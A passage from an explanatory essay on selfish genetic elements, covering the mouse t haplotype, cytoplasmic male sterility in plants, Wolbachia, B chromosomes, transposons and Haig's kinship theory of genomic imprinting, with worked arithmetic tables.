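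*H* = (*H*/2 + *mH* − *mH*²) / (1 − *mH*²/2).

Dividing by *H* and rearranging gives (1 − *H*)² = (1 − *m*)/*m*, and so

*H* = 1 − √((1 − *m*)/*m*).

With fair transmission (*m* = 0.5), *H* is zero, so a lethal gene with no drive disappears. With *m* = 0.9, the square root is 1/3 and *H* is 2/3, so two-thirds of adults should carry the *t* haplotype and a fifth of all embryos should die of it.

The share of carriers among wild mice is far lower than this. *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely* reports about 10 per cent, and Lenington (1991), in *Behavioral reduction in the transmission of deleterious t-haplotypes by wild house mice*, reports about 25 per cent. Researchers call this shortfall the *t* paradox.

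One explanation is that drive is weaker in nature than in the laboratory. Lenington found that wild males transmitted *t* considerably less often in litters conceived just after the female had given birth than in those from an ordinary cycle. *Mendelian inheritance of t haplotypes in house mouse* reports Mendelian transmission in the litters of trapped pregnant females. But by the formula, average transmission would have to fall to 64 per cent to leave 25 per cent of adults as carriers, and to about 55 per cent to leave 10 per cent. Truly Mendelian transmission everywhere would leave none. Weaker drive could account for some of the gap in some places, but it does not easily explain the gap in populations where drive is known to be strong.

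Multiple mating does better. The table uses the same arithmetic, but in its last row half of all litters have two competing fathers, and a +/*t* male sires 15 per cent of a litter when his rival is +/+.

| Assumptions | Share of adults that are +/*t* |
|---|---|
| 90% transmission, females mate once | 67% |
| 64% transmission, females mate once | 25% |
| 55% transmission, females mate once | 10% |
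| 90% transmission, two mates for half of all litters | 33% |

Multiple mating at that rate halves the expected frequency. If more than about 63 per cent of litters involved such a contest, a rare *t* haplotype could not spread.

A long-term study of a free-living population in a barn near Zurich also supports this. In *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011) reported that the frequency of *t* fell significantly over five and a half years. Drive and embryo deaths could not explain the fall, which was especially surprising because +/*t* females outlived +/+ females. The haplotype later disappeared from the population as multiple mating increased.

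As far as the evidence goes, multiple mating by females holds *t* down but did not evolve to do so. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* examined 682 litters and found neither selection for multiple mating nor more of it among +/*t* females, who stand to lose most from *t* sperm. The test was weak, since only about 1 per cent of matings would have been between two carriers. Females might also avoid *t* through mate choice. Lindholm and colleagues found that the female's genotype affected how often +/*t* males transmitted *t*, so some selection among sperm may occur inside her.

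### Mice that leave home

The *t* haplotype would matter much more to the debate over agents if it changed how mice behave. Runge and Lindholm (2018), in *Carrying a selfish genetic element predicts increased migration propensity*, reported that it does. They followed four groups in the same barn using genetic samples, radio transmitters and regular headcounts, and studied young mice because they are the ones that usually move. Carriers of both sexes were more likely to switch groups or leave the barn. At average density, carriers were 48 per cent more likely to emigrate, and the difference grew by 13 percentage points when density was one standard deviation (46 per cent) higher.

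The idea behind the study is that *t* does worst where mice are crowded, because females there mate with more males. It also does badly where many mice carry it, because carriers then mate with each other. A carrier that leaves may find a place with neither problem.

An observational study cannot show that the *t* haplotype caused the moves, so Runge and Lindholm (2021) ran the trials reported in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*. They put 136 young laboratory-bred descendants of the barn mice into outdoor enclosures of seven square metres, in twelve cohorts of eight or sixteen. Half of each cohort carried *t* and half were female. A mouse could leave only by swimming across a water barrier to another cage.

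Twenty-four mice crossed, 16 carriers and 8 non-carriers. A quarter of the carriers left at each density, compared with 20 per cent of the non-carriers at low density and 8 per cent at high density. In a statistical model that accounted for when each mouse left, the effect of genotype was barely significant (*p* = 0.049, or 0.03 after allowing for the fact that males left more often). The raw count is weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would occur about 15 times in 100 if carriers and non-carriers were equally likely to leave. The strongest point in the result's favour is that it went in the direction the field study predicted.

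The evidence for the rest of the prediction was weaker. Density made no significant difference to the gap between carriers and non-carriers, and carriers ran no more on a wheel. Carriers were no more likely to come out of a cardboard tunnel into a set of connected cages, though those that did explored the cages more thoroughly. Whether a mouse came out predicted whether it would cross the water, but how much it explored did not. Heavy carriers left much sooner than heavy non-carriers, but nobody had predicted this effect, and Runge and Lindholm call the finding exploratory. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* adds that more than 99 per cent of the mice born in the enclosures never used the exit, so the result applies to adolescents placed among strangers.

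The carriers' extra movement has other possible explanations. Non-carriers might drive them out, although Runge and Lindholm found no evidence that mice in this population can tell who carries *t*. The movement might also be a side effect of a gene locked inside the inversions that was never selected for its effect on dispersal. In an older experiment, however, adult carriers were less active and less likely to settle into an exploratory routine (Auclair, König and Lindholm, 2013, *A Selfish Genetic Element Influencing Longevity Correlates with Reactive Behavioural Traits*). The researchers had reasoned that +/*t* females should be more cautious because they live longer and so have more to lose. The results partly supported this prediction, which treated the mouse as an agent acting in her own interest.

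*Selfish migrants* used a simulation to test whether selection on the *t* haplotype could increase dispersal. The simulation had 49 patches, each supporting about 50 mice, and mice that moved had a 30 per cent chance of dying on the way. Each copy of the chromosome carried its own genes for how readily its bearer left. *t* consistently evolved to make carriers leave more often, especially from crowded patches, because of its two handicaps, poor sperm competition and the fate of *t*/*t* mice. This happened only when patches differed moderately in how many mice they could support.

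The simulation also assumed that the *t* version of the dispersal genes always overrides the + version in the same mouse, partly because *t* often died out when the two were averaged. It put dispersal genes only on this pair of chromosomes, so no gene elsewhere could evolve to resist. These assumptions closely resemble Gardner and Úbeda's device of giving one gene full control of a trait, so we cannot tell from the result whether real mice behave that way or whether the rest of the genome has already suppressed the effect.

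### What each position predicts

The three positions agree on every observation about sperm. Okasha's warning about the fly applies equally to the mouse. A biologist who looks for some benefit to the male from crippling half his sperm will not find one.

The disagreement matters more for suppression. Scott and West expect selection on the rest of the genome to restore fair transmission. *D. simulans* mostly fits that prediction, though its males now depend on their suppressors. The *t* haplotype fits it less well. It is perhaps two million years old, and males that carry it still pass it to 90 per cent of their young. It stays scarce largely because it harms its carriers and because of a mating habit that seems to exist for other reasons.

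The positions could disagree about dispersal, but the evidence from mice is easy to overstate. The University of Zurich's *A Selfish Gene Makes Mice into Migrants* reports the researchers' belief that the supergene "manipulates the mice's behavior" in order to spread. But a male who does badly in sperm competition may also be better off leaving a crowded barn. Suppose he would sire 4 young by staying and 10 by moving, and has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the move. Moving then gives him 6 on average. Whether he stays or moves, the *t* haplotype is passed to 90 per cent of his young and a gene on another chromosome to half. If we count only his own young, the haplotype and the rest of the genome therefore favour the same choice, and a biologist may accurately say that the mouse leaves to find females who mate once.

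Conflict could arise through a carrier's sons. Those that inherit *t* benefit from living where females mate once, and *t* gains more from their success than other genes do, since it passes to nearly all of their young. Runge and Lindholm make a similar point about carrier females, whose own fertility does not depend on sperm competition. Selection on *t* could therefore favour leaving at risks that would be too high for the mouse as a whole. The gene's-eye view predicts these extra departures, and genes on other chromosomes that reduce them. If behaviour outside the testes serves the organism, as the fitness-maximising view predicts, carriers should leave only as often as benefits a mouse with their handicaps. Okasha can accept either result, but extra departures would extend the disunity from the testes to the behaviour of the whole animal, the level at which he thinks talk of goals belongs.

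The deciding experiment would move some young carriers at random to new groups, leave others at home, and count both their total descendants and their copies of *t* over at least two generations, after applying the death rate of real migrants to those moved. If wild carriers leave home in conditions where moving gives them fewer descendants but more copies of *t*, they have a trait that no mouse would choose for itself. Runge and Lindholm say that nothing is yet known about how well carriers fare as immigrants, so the sperm are the only clear case at present.

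## Male-sterile plants and other selfish genetic elements

Driving chromosomes in flies and mice disable some of a male's sperm, but in some plants a mitochondrial gene removes male function completely. These plants make no working pollen, but their ovules are normal and become seeds when another plant's pollen fertilises them. Biologists call this cytoplasmic male sterility because its cause is in the cytoplasm, not the nucleus. According to *Pentatricopeptide repeat 153 (PPR153) restores maize C-type cytoplasmic male sterility*, it occurs in at least 140 plant species.

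In most plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation through seeds but not pollen. A mitochondrial gene can therefore stop pollen production without reducing its own transmission, and it is passed on more often if the plant uses the saved resources to make more seeds. Nuclear genes pass through both seeds and pollen, so the same change usually reduces their transmission greatly.

### How maize mitochondria stop pollen

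The best-known sterility gene comes from maize with "T" (Texas) cytoplasm. Breeders valued these plants because hybrid seed requires a mother plant that cannot pollinate itself. T maize accounted for about 85 per cent of American hybrid seed until an epidemic of southern corn leaf blight in 1970, according to *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial genomes of maize CMS-S subtypes*. T maize shows how a sterility gene works, but because breeders spread it, it is not evidence that such genes spread in the wild.

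Plant mitochondrial DNA often breaks and rejoins in a new order, and *The Role of Non-Coding RNAs in Cytoplasmic Male Sterility in Flowering Plants* attributes the gene, *T-urf13*, to at least seven such events. They joined pieces of *atp6*, which codes for part of the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, to pieces of *rrn26*, which codes for an RNA in the machinery that builds proteins. Working copies of both genes remain elsewhere in the mitochondrial DNA, so the plant grows normally. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* reports that about 88 per cent of the new gene comes from a stretch of *rrn26* that ordinarily codes for no protein.

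Dewey, Timothy and Levings (1987), in *A mitochondrial protein associated with cytoplasmic male sterility in the T cytoplasm*, showed that the patchwork gene produces a protein. Using antibodies against a short synthetic piece of the predicted protein, they detected URF13, a small protein in the mitochondrial membranes that only T maize makes. Hack, Lin and colleagues, in *T-URF13 Protein from Mitochondria of Texas Male-Sterile Maize (Zea mays L.)*, found it in all the T mitochondria they tested, notably those of the tapetum, the layer of cells that feeds developing pollen. In T maize, the inner folds of the tapetum's mitochondria degenerate and the pollen fails.

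It is still unclear why URF13, which is also present in roots and shoots, ruins only the anthers. When certain molecules bind to URF13, it forms pores in the inner mitochondrial membrane, and the cell dies. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* describes this as a further toxic mechanism of the protein. Toxins from the blight fungus are among those molecules, which helps to explain the epidemic. But a healthy anther contains no fungus, so pores can explain the loss of pollen only if the tapetum has some substance of its own that acts like these toxins.

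### Genes that bring the pollen back

Nuclear genes called restorers can undo the sterility. In T maize, the restorer *Rf1* lowers the amount of URF13. In "Rf8 and Rf\* Mediate Unique T-Urf13-Transcript Accumulation", Dill, Wise and Schnable (1997) found that *Rf8*, an unrelated gene elsewhere in the genome, can partly replace *Rf1*. Both genes shorten the RNA copied from *T-urf13*, but to different lengths, which suggests that they cut it in different places. Another restorer, *Rf2*, does not act on the sterility gene. It codes for an enzyme, which researchers have proposed makes up for metabolic damage done by the remaining URF13.

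Most known restorers code for pentatricopeptide repeat (PPR) proteins, which normally process RNA in mitochondria and chloroplasts. Each contains many repeats of a 35-amino-acid motif, and variations among the repeats allow the protein to bind a particular RNA sequence. Maize has an estimated 521 PPR genes, so when a new sterility gene appears, the nucleus already has hundreds of genes of the right kind, and a small change in one of them might let its protein bind the new RNA. Gaborieau, Brown and Mireau (2016), in *The Propensity of Pentatricopeptide Repeat Genes to Evolve into Restorers*, argue that this is why restorers so often come from this family.

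### How many extra seeds a sterility gene needs

Suppose that no plant fertilises itself and that an average hermaphrodite produces 100 seeds and fathers 100 on other plants. Each copy of a nuclear gene has an even chance of being in each of those 200 seeds, so it leaves 100 copies on average. A male-sterile plant, or female, fathers no seeds. The table shows what happens if a female produces more seeds than a hermaphrodite.

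| | Hermaphrodite, 100 seeds | Female, 110 seeds | Female, 210 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies left by one nuclear gene copy | 100 | 55 | 105 |
| Seeds that receive the plant's mitochondria | 100 | 110 | 210 |

A mitochondrial gene for male sterility spreads if females set any more seed than hermaphrodites, while a nuclear one spreads only if they set more than twice as much. Between these thresholds, selection on mitochondrial genes favours sterility and selection on nuclear genes opposes it. If females set more than twice as much seed, selection on both favours sterility and there is no conflict.

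The nuclear threshold falls when hermaphrodites fertilise themselves, because inbred seeds often do badly and a female avoids producing them. Charlesworth and Charlesworth (1978), in *A Model for the Evolution of Dioecy and Gynodioecy*, showed that a nuclear sterility gene spreads if and only if

1 + *k* > 2(1 − *sδ*),

where 1 + *k* is a female's ovule production relative to a hermaphrodite's, *s* is the share of a hermaphrodite's ovules that it fertilises itself, and *δ* is the proportion by which inbreeding reduces a seed's chance of survival. With no selfing, the right-hand side is 2. If *s* and *δ* are both 0.5, it is 1.5. If *sδ* exceeds 0.5, the gene can spread even when females produce no extra ovules.

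Their model also limits how common a nuclear gene can make females. Females can never outnumber hermaphrodites, and with no selfing, a gene that gives females 2.5 times as many ovules as hermaphrodites stops spreading when a sixth of the plants are female. This limit does not apply to a mitochondrial gene. If females set 10 per cent more seed, the ratio of sterile to fertile mitochondria rises by 10 per cent a generation, so a gene that starts in one plant in a thousand is in half of them after 73 generations. It keeps spreading until there is too little pollen to fertilise the females' extra ovules.

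Long before then, selection strongly favours nuclear restorers. Suppose three quarters of the plants are females that produce 110 seeds each, and the rest are hermaphrodites that produce 100 each. The hermaphrodites father every seed in the population, an average of 430 each. A nuclear gene copy in a female passes to half her seeds, so it leaves 55 copies. If that plant also carried a restorer and became an ordinary hermaphrodite, the same gene copy would leave 265 copies, because it would pass to half of the plant's own 100 seeds and half of the 430 it fathered.

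Measured seed advantages can fall between the thresholds. *Sexual dimorphism and female advantage hypothesis in the gynomonoecious-gynodioecious Dianthus plumarius (Caryophyllaceae)* estimates that females of this garden pink have an advantage of about 1.7, and cites 1.62 for a related species. It takes the value as a sign that mitochondrial genes are involved, but this follows only if selfing is rare or inbreeding does little harm. If hermaphrodites self-fertilise half their ovules and half the resulting seeds fail, a nuclear gene needs an advantage of only 1.5.

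### Sterility hidden in thale cress

Females live alongside hermaphrodites in fewer than 1 per cent of flowering plant species, according to *How Do Females Persist*. But a species in which every plant makes pollen may still carry a sterility gene if every plant also carries a restorer. Crossing such plants with distant relatives that lack the restorer can expose the sterility gene.

Gobron, Waszczak and colleagues (2013), in *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past*, found a case in thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, the standard laboratory plant. They crossed a line from Tajikistan, Sha, with one from Italy, Mr-0. The offspring were fertile when Mr-0 was the mother but made no working pollen when Sha was the mother. The sterile plants set seed when the researchers pollinated them by hand, so only the male function had failed. Because both crosses produced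 the same mixture of nuclear genes, the cause had to lie in the Sha cytoplasm.

The researchers then pollinated the sterile hybrids with Sha. Of the 189 offspring, 44 were sterile or nearly so. This is close to the quarter expected if sterility requires two Mr-0 alleles on different chromosomes, since half the offspring inherit each one. The Mr-0 alleles are unusual because they override the Sha restorers when a plant has one of each, whereas in most known systems the restorer is dominant.

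To find the gene responsible, Gobron and colleagues compared Sha with a line from Kazakhstan whose cytoplasm is almost identical but does not cause sterility. The main difference was a stretch of rearranged mitochondrial DNA containing a new gene, *orf117Sha*. Among the lines crossed with Mr-0, every cytoplasm that caused sterility had the gene, and no other did. Its predicted protein also resembles one that researchers suspect of causing sterility in a mustard crop. Of 240 lines from across the species, 32 carried the gene, and all 32 belonged to a single genetic group of 91 lines centred on Central Asia and Russia.

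The restorers are more widespread than the gene they block. Gobron and colleagues crossed Sha with seven lines from elsewhere in the species and bred the hybrids back to those lines for three generations. Six of the seven combinations stayed fertile, so those lines must have restorers even though the sterility gene is absent from their genetic groups. Their ancestors may have carried the gene and lost it, or the restorers may have evolved earlier with some other function.

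Thale cress now mostly fertilises itself, so a female plant would receive little pollen and a sterility gene could hardly spread. Gobron and colleagues therefore suggest that the gene spread before the species switched from outcrossing to selfing, at least several hundred thousand years ago. The evidence for this history is indirect. *Causes and consequences of cytonuclear incompatibility in hybrids of flowering plants* reports that hybrids between distant populations often have defective anthers when their mitochondrial and nuclear genes do not match, but such mismatches can also arise by chance.

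Monkeyflowers provide a better test of whether selection was involved. *A cytonuclear incompatibility causes anther sterility in Mimulus hybrids* (2006) reports that some second-generation hybrids between two species produced no pollen, but only if their cytoplasm came from *Mimulus guttatus*. *Selfish evolution of cytonuclear hybrid incompatibility in Mimulus* (Case, Finseth and colleagues, 2016) compares the restorer region of the genome in two neighbouring *M. guttatus* populations, only one of which has the sterility gene. If the restorers had changed by chance, the region should look much the same in both populations, but only the one with the sterility gene had the pattern left by an allele that has recently become common through strong selection.

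Once both the sterility gene and its restorer are in every plant, the gene produces no females and loses its advantage. *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Contributes to Hybrid Incompatibility Between Subspecies of Arabidopsis lyrata* adds that if the restorer reduces fitness, selection then favours mutations that destroy the sterility gene. Scott and West would expect this outcome, since the rest of the genome has suppressed the sterility gene. But the conflict does not always end this way. Frank (1989), in *The evolutionary dynamics of cytoplasmic male sterility*, notes that wild populations with females tend to keep several types of sterile cytoplasm, each of which only some restorers can suppress.

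Okasha attributes the sterility to the goals of the mitochondrial genes, and Wilson replies that one can still say the plant tolerates it. The seed thresholds determine when the sterility needs an explanation like Okasha's. If a plant doubled its seed output by giving up pollen, the change would benefit all its genes, and biologists could explain it without mentioning mitochondria.

### Mitochondrial mutations that harm males

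Animal mitochondria also pass only through the mother, which leaves males vulnerable to mutations that harm them. Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy is caused by mitochondrial mutations that destroy the optic nerve, usually in early adulthood. An estimated half of the men who carry one of these mutations lose their sight, compared with about one in ten women. A blind man may have fewer children, but he would not have passed on his mitochondria anyway. Selection can remove the mutation only through its effects on women or their children, who may be affected if, say, a blind man needs his sisters' help.

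The blindness harms the man's nuclear genes and makes almost no difference to his mitochondrial ones. Because no mitochondrial gene gains from it, it is not a conflict in Gardner and Úbeda's sense. It would be one if the mutation also gave daughters more children. Even without that benefit, the case violates Okasha's condition in a small way, because selection has never shaped a man's mitochondria for his own reproduction.

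### Wolbachia

*Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects and, like mitochondria, passes to the next generation through eggs. Some strains kill the sons of infected mothers. Suppose a female butterfly lays 100 eggs, and five sons and five daughters normally survive. If the sons die early and leave more food for their sisters, perhaps six daughters survive. Six daughters instead of five can then pass on the bacteria, but the mother has six surviving offspring instead of ten.

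In Samoa, such a strain once left the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* with about 100 females for every male. Within ten generations the sexes were about equal again, because a nuclear gene that keeps infected sons alive had spread. This is among the fastest known examples of suppression, as one would expect when a surviving son has so many potential mates.

The death of the butterfly's sons is caused by another organism, *Wolbachia*, just as a fluke causes an infected ant's nightly climb. Gardner and Úbeda nonetheless classify *Wolbachia* genes with mitochondrial genes as cytoplasmic genes. Mitochondria also descend from bacteria, so ancestry does not settle which of the two is part of the insect. We can apply Okasha's condition without settling this, since in either case the trait evolved for something other than the butterfly's fitness.

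### B chromosomes

B chromosomes are chromosomes that some members of a species carry in addition to the normal set. Many persist through drive in female meiosis, which produces one egg and some small cells that die. A B chromosome that gets into the egg more than half the time can spread even if it harms its carrier. Gardner and Úbeda cite examples in a grasshopper and a lily.

The paternal sex ratio chromosome (PSR) of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* passes through sperm. In these wasps, fertilised eggs normally become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, which have only their mother's chromosomes. When a sperm with PSR fertilises an egg, PSR destroys all the sperm's other chromosomes. The egg then develops into a son with his mother's chromosomes and PSR. A male that carries PSR therefore loses the rest of his genetic contribution in nearly every egg he fertilises.

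Suppose females fertilise 80 of every 100 eggs. The mate of an ordinary male then has 20 sons, and the mate of a PSR male has 100 sons, 80 of them with PSR. While PSR is rare and mating is random, the ratio of PSR males to ordinary males quadruples each generation. If females fertilised only 40 of every 100 eggs, the ratio would fall by a third. In nature the wasps often mate in small groups where they hatched. This holds PSR back because broods fathered by PSR males contain no females for the sons to mate with.

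A PSR male passes on PSR but none of his other genes, so his courtship benefits only PSR. But Okasha's condition concerns why a trait evolved, and courtship evolved in males that had daughters. A biologist can still explain courtship as a means of reproduction, even though it fails in this male. Only the destruction of his chromosomes cannot be explained in terms of his fitness.

### Transposable elements

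Transposable elements, or transposons, are inherited on ordinary chromosomes through both eggs and sperm, but they improve their chances of being passed on by copying themselves to new places in the genome. An element with one copy reaches half of its carrier's offspring. With copies on two different chromosomes it reaches three quarters, and with copies on three, seven eighths. Sequences derived from such elements make up nearly half of the human genome.

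In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, selfish elements called P elements can cause sterility. When males that carry them mate with females from a strain without them, almost all the offspring can be sterile if they develop at about 29°C. The reverse cross produces fertile offspring because mothers that carry P elements put small RNAs into their eggs that silence them. As in thale cress, the damage appears only when the cross separates the selfish element from its suppressor, though here the mother supplies the suppressor.

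The sterility of these flies benefits nothing, not even the P element, which cannot pass through a sterile fly. The P element's copying evolved because it leaves more copies, but the sterility is only a side effect of uncontrolled copying. Describing it in the agent language that suits the mitochondrial genes in a male-sterile plant would therefore be misleading. Copies that affect no trait also leave unity of purpose intact, however much of the genome they occupy, because Okasha's condition applies to traits.

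### Does inheritance from one parent create conflict or limit it?

Male-sterile plants suggest that inheriting mitochondria from only one parent is a source of conflict, and *How did a duplicated gene copy evolve into a restorer-of-fertility gene* also holds that maternal inheritance favours male sterility. If mitochondrial genes passed equally through seeds and pollen, as nuclear genes do, a sterility gene would have to double the number of seeds to make up for the lost pollen.

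Mitochondria have no meiosis to make their transmission fair, and those that copy themselves fastest can displace the others in a cell. For this reason, Okasha lists inheritance from one parent among the mechanisms that suppress conflict. Suppose that both parents passed on mitochondria, and that a mutant type took over every cell it entered but reduced its carrier's seeds and pollen by 40 per cent. An ordinary hermaphrodite produces 100 seeds and fathers 100 more. A carrier would produce 60 and father 60, and all 120 would carry the mutant type. Because this is more than the 100 seeds an ordinary plant produces, the mutant type would spread. If only seeds transmitted mitochondria, the carrier would pass the mutant type to 60 seeds while an ordinary plant passed its own type to 100, and the mutant type would disappear.

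Inheritance from one parent therefore replaces one conflict with another. It blocks mitochondria that harm both seeds and pollen, but lets through those that harm only pollen or only males. The plant is probably better off, because a fast-copying mitochondrion inherited from both parents could cut its reproduction through both seeds and pollen by nearly half and still spread, whereas a sterility gene can spread only if seed production rises. This benefit does not prove that inheritance from one parent evolved for this reason.

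Mitochondria can still compete within a single plant because new mutations arise there. *T-urf13* and *orf117Sha* must each have begun in one of the many mitochondrial genomes in a cell. Each then had to become common, by chance or by copying faster, in a line of cells that led to seeds before it could make a whole plant sterile.

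## Parental conflict as an explanation of genomic imprinting

Driving chromosomes and mitochondria conflict with the rest of the genome because they pass to the next generation by unusual routes. An imprinted gene has the ordinary even chance of entering any egg or sperm, but whether it is active in the offspring depends on which parent it came from. Ågren and Clark describe imprinting as breaking Mendel's rules for the expression of genes but not for their transmission. Ågren and Patten put the number of imprinted genes in mammal and seed plant genomes at a few hundred.

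An animal with one defective copy of a gene usually has a working copy to fall back on, but if the gene is imprinted, the working copy may be the silenced one. *Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases* (2025) explains that a single mutation or chemical change can therefore alter an imprinted gene's function, which makes these genes unusually prone to cause disease. Some advantage must outweigh that risk. David Haig's explanation is that an animal's maternal and paternal genes are not equally related to its family.

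### How a gene carries a record of its parent

In mammals, the cells that become eggs and sperm attach chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA and modify the histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. *Do social insects support Haig's kin theory* notes that the offspring's cells preserve these marks throughout development. The DNA sequence stays the same, but eggs and sperm carry marks in different places, so a cell can treat the two copies of a gene differently.

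Soon after fertilisation the embryo removes most methyl groups from its DNA but keeps the imprints, which its enzymes copy whenever a cell divides. The line of cells that will produce the embryo's own eggs or sperm instead erases the imprints from both parents and later adds new ones that match the embryo's sex. A man who received a silent copy of a gene from his mother can therefore pass it to his children as an active one.

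A methyl mark can turn a gene on or off, depending on what it blocks, as two mouse genes show. *Igf2* codes for insulin-like growth factor 2 (IGF2), a protein that makes a fetus grow. On the mother's copy, a control region near the gene carries no methyl groups, so a protein binds there and cuts *Igf2* off from the DNA that would switch it on. On the father's copy, methyl groups keep the protein away, so the gene is active. *Igf2r* codes for a receptor that removes IGF2. On the mother's copy, methyl groups from the egg switch off an RNA that would otherwise silence the gene, so that copy is the active one.

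Biologists discovered that the maternal and paternal genomes contribute differently to development before they identified any imprinted genes. *The Importance of Imprinting in the Human Placenta* describes experiments of the early 1980s in which researchers moved pronuclei, the separate nuclei of egg and sperm, between fertilised mouse eggs. Embryos with two maternal or two paternal sets of chromosomes had the right number of chromosomes but could not develop normally. Researchers identified the first imprinted mouse genes in 1991 and linked imprinting to methylation in 1993.

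### Haig's kinship theory

Haig and Mark Westoby published the first version of the kinship theory in 1989 to explain gene expression in seeds. *Genomic imprinting in mammalian development* (Moore and Haig, 1991) applied it to the nutrients that a mammalian mother transfers to her young. *Parental antagonism, relatedness asymmetries, and genomic imprinting* (Haig, 1997) extended it to all interactions among relatives by giving an individual's maternal and paternal alleles separate values of relatedness. An allele is "parentally antagonistic" if it raises inclusive fitness when inherited from one parent and lowers it when inherited from the other. Selection then favours alleles that are active only when inherited from the parent through which they raise inclusive fitness.

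Suppose the mother of a fetus will have more young, half of them by a different father. A maternal gene in the fetus has a relatedness of 0.5 to each later sibling because they share a mother. A paternal gene has a relatedness of 0.5 to siblings with the same father and zero to the others, so its average relatedness is 0.25.

Suppose that drawing more nutrients from the mother would give the fetus one more offspring but reduce its later siblings' total number of offspring by some amount. The table multiplies that reduction by each relatedness value, and the last column uses their average, 0.375.

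| Cost to later siblings | Effect for a maternal gene (0.5) | Effect for a paternal gene (0.25) | Effect for the whole organism (0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 2.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| 3.2 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4.4 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.65 |

If the cost is below 2, selection on both maternal and paternal genes favours taking the nutrients. If it is above 4, selection on both opposes taking them. Between 2 and 4, selection on paternal genes favours taking them and selection on maternal genes opposes it. Taking them is best for the organism as a whole if the cost is below about 2.7.

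Ordinary kinship also gives 0.375, because the fetus's later siblings are an even mixture of full siblings, with a relatedness of 0.5, and maternal half-siblings, with a relatedness of 0.25. The effects for the two gene copies also add up to twice the effect for the organism. As Gardner and Ubeda note, averaging the two copies' interests gives the organism's optimum.

Selection does this averaging by itself when a gene's effect does not depend on which parent it came from. Over the generations, half of an allele's copies come from mothers and half from fathers, so selection acts on the allele's average success across the two cases, and the allele evolves towards what is best for the organism. Imprinting allows a different outcome because an allele can then have one effect when it comes from a mother and another when it comes from a father.

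The theory is often called "parental conflict", a misleading name because the conflict is between gene copies inside the offspring. Ågren and Clark describe imprinting as a contest between mother and father, but Haig (2014) stresses that conflict between genes of maternal and paternal origin differs from conflict between mothers and fathers. Gene copies can also switch sides between generations, since a gene that a woman inherited from her father is paternal in her but maternal in a child who inherits it from her.

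The size of the conflict between maternal and paternal genes depends on how females mate. *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians* (2024) notes that under strict monogamy there should be none. If all later siblings share the offspring's father, paternal genes have a relatedness of 0.5 to them, the same as maternal genes. If none do, paternal relatedness is zero, and effects on those siblings do not influence selection on paternal genes.

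### Why one copy falls silent

A difference in relatedness explains why the two copies of a gene should be active at different levels. Haig's "loudest voice prevails" principle explains why one of them should shut down completely, which is less obvious.

Suppose that a fetus makes *X* units of a growth factor. On a convenient scale, one more unit raises the fetus's own reproductive success by 3/*X*, so each unit helps less than the one before, and lowers that of its later siblings by 1. For a gene with relatedness *r* to those siblings, the best total is reached when 3/*X* equals *r*, which is at 6 units for maternal genes, 12 for paternal genes and 8 for the organism. Without imprinting, each copy makes 4 units, which gives the organism's best total of 8.

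Once an allele's activity can depend on which parent it came from, selection moves the maternal copy's output towards the level that brings the total to 6, and the paternal copy's output towards the level that brings it to 12.

| Stage | Maternal copy | Paternal copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imprinting | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Maternal output evolves | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Paternal output evolves | 2 | 10 | 12 |
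| Maternal output evolves again | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Paternal output evolves again | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The process stops when the maternal copy's output reaches zero, with the paternal copy's output at the level that is best for paternal genes. Real changes would be smaller and would overlap, but *Sexual selection modulates genetic conflicts and patterns of genomic imprinting* explains that the outcome would be the same. If one copy makes a little less and the other a little more, the total doesn't change, and selection continues to favour further changes in both directions.

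*Retrotransposon gag-like 1 (RTL1) and the molecular evolution of self-targeting imprinted microRNAs* represents an allele's strategy as a pair of numbers, its output when inherited from the mother and its output when inherited from the father. When paternal genes favour a higher total output than maternal genes do, the unbeatable pair is {0, *X*}, which here is {0, 12}. The principle also applies to traits other than growth. *Ecology drives intragenomic conflict over menopause* models a gene that raises female fertility, where selection favours higher output from maternal copies. Each rise in the maternal copy's output leads to a fall in the paternal copy's, until the paternal copy is silent.

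The organism is worse off at 12 units than at 8. The twelfth unit adds about 0.25 to its own reproductive success and takes 1 from that of its siblings, which counts as 0.375 when weighted by the organism's average relatedness to them. The paternal copy's gain therefore reduces the organism's inclusive fitness, even though meiosis has worked normally.

Population geneticists object that a model of this kind predicts where evolution should stop but doesn't show that a population can get there. Ågren and Patten report that such models omit dominance, interactions between genes, and the intermediate alleles between ordinary and imprinted expression. Explicit genetic models confirm that imprinting can evolve when relatedness through the mother differs from relatedness through the father, but only under narrow assumptions, such as every female having exactly two mates.

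### When growth factors and suppressors evolve together

The pattern reverses for a gene that restrains growth, with the paternal copy silent and the maternal copy active. A fetus can then have a growth factor expressed only from the father's copy and a growth suppressor expressed only from the mother's, with no obvious limit to the escalation between the two loci.

In the same example, suppose each unit of suppressor cancels one unit of growth factor. The paternal growth factor is at 12 units, and selection raises the maternal suppressor to 6, leaving a net of 6. The growth factor then rises to 18 and the suppressor to 12. After a few more rounds, the fetus makes 30 units of growth factor and 24 of suppressor, and the net is still 6.

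This wastes the organism's resources on two substances that largely cancel, and it makes the organism more vulnerable to mutation. When the levels were 12 and 6, losing the suppressor would have doubled net growth. At 30 and 24, losing it multiplies net growth by five. Gardner and Ubeda therefore expect harmful mutations to have larger effects at loci in conflict than elsewhere. They give the example of Prader–Willi syndrome, a human disorder in which the paternal copies of some genes on chromosome 15 are missing or silent.

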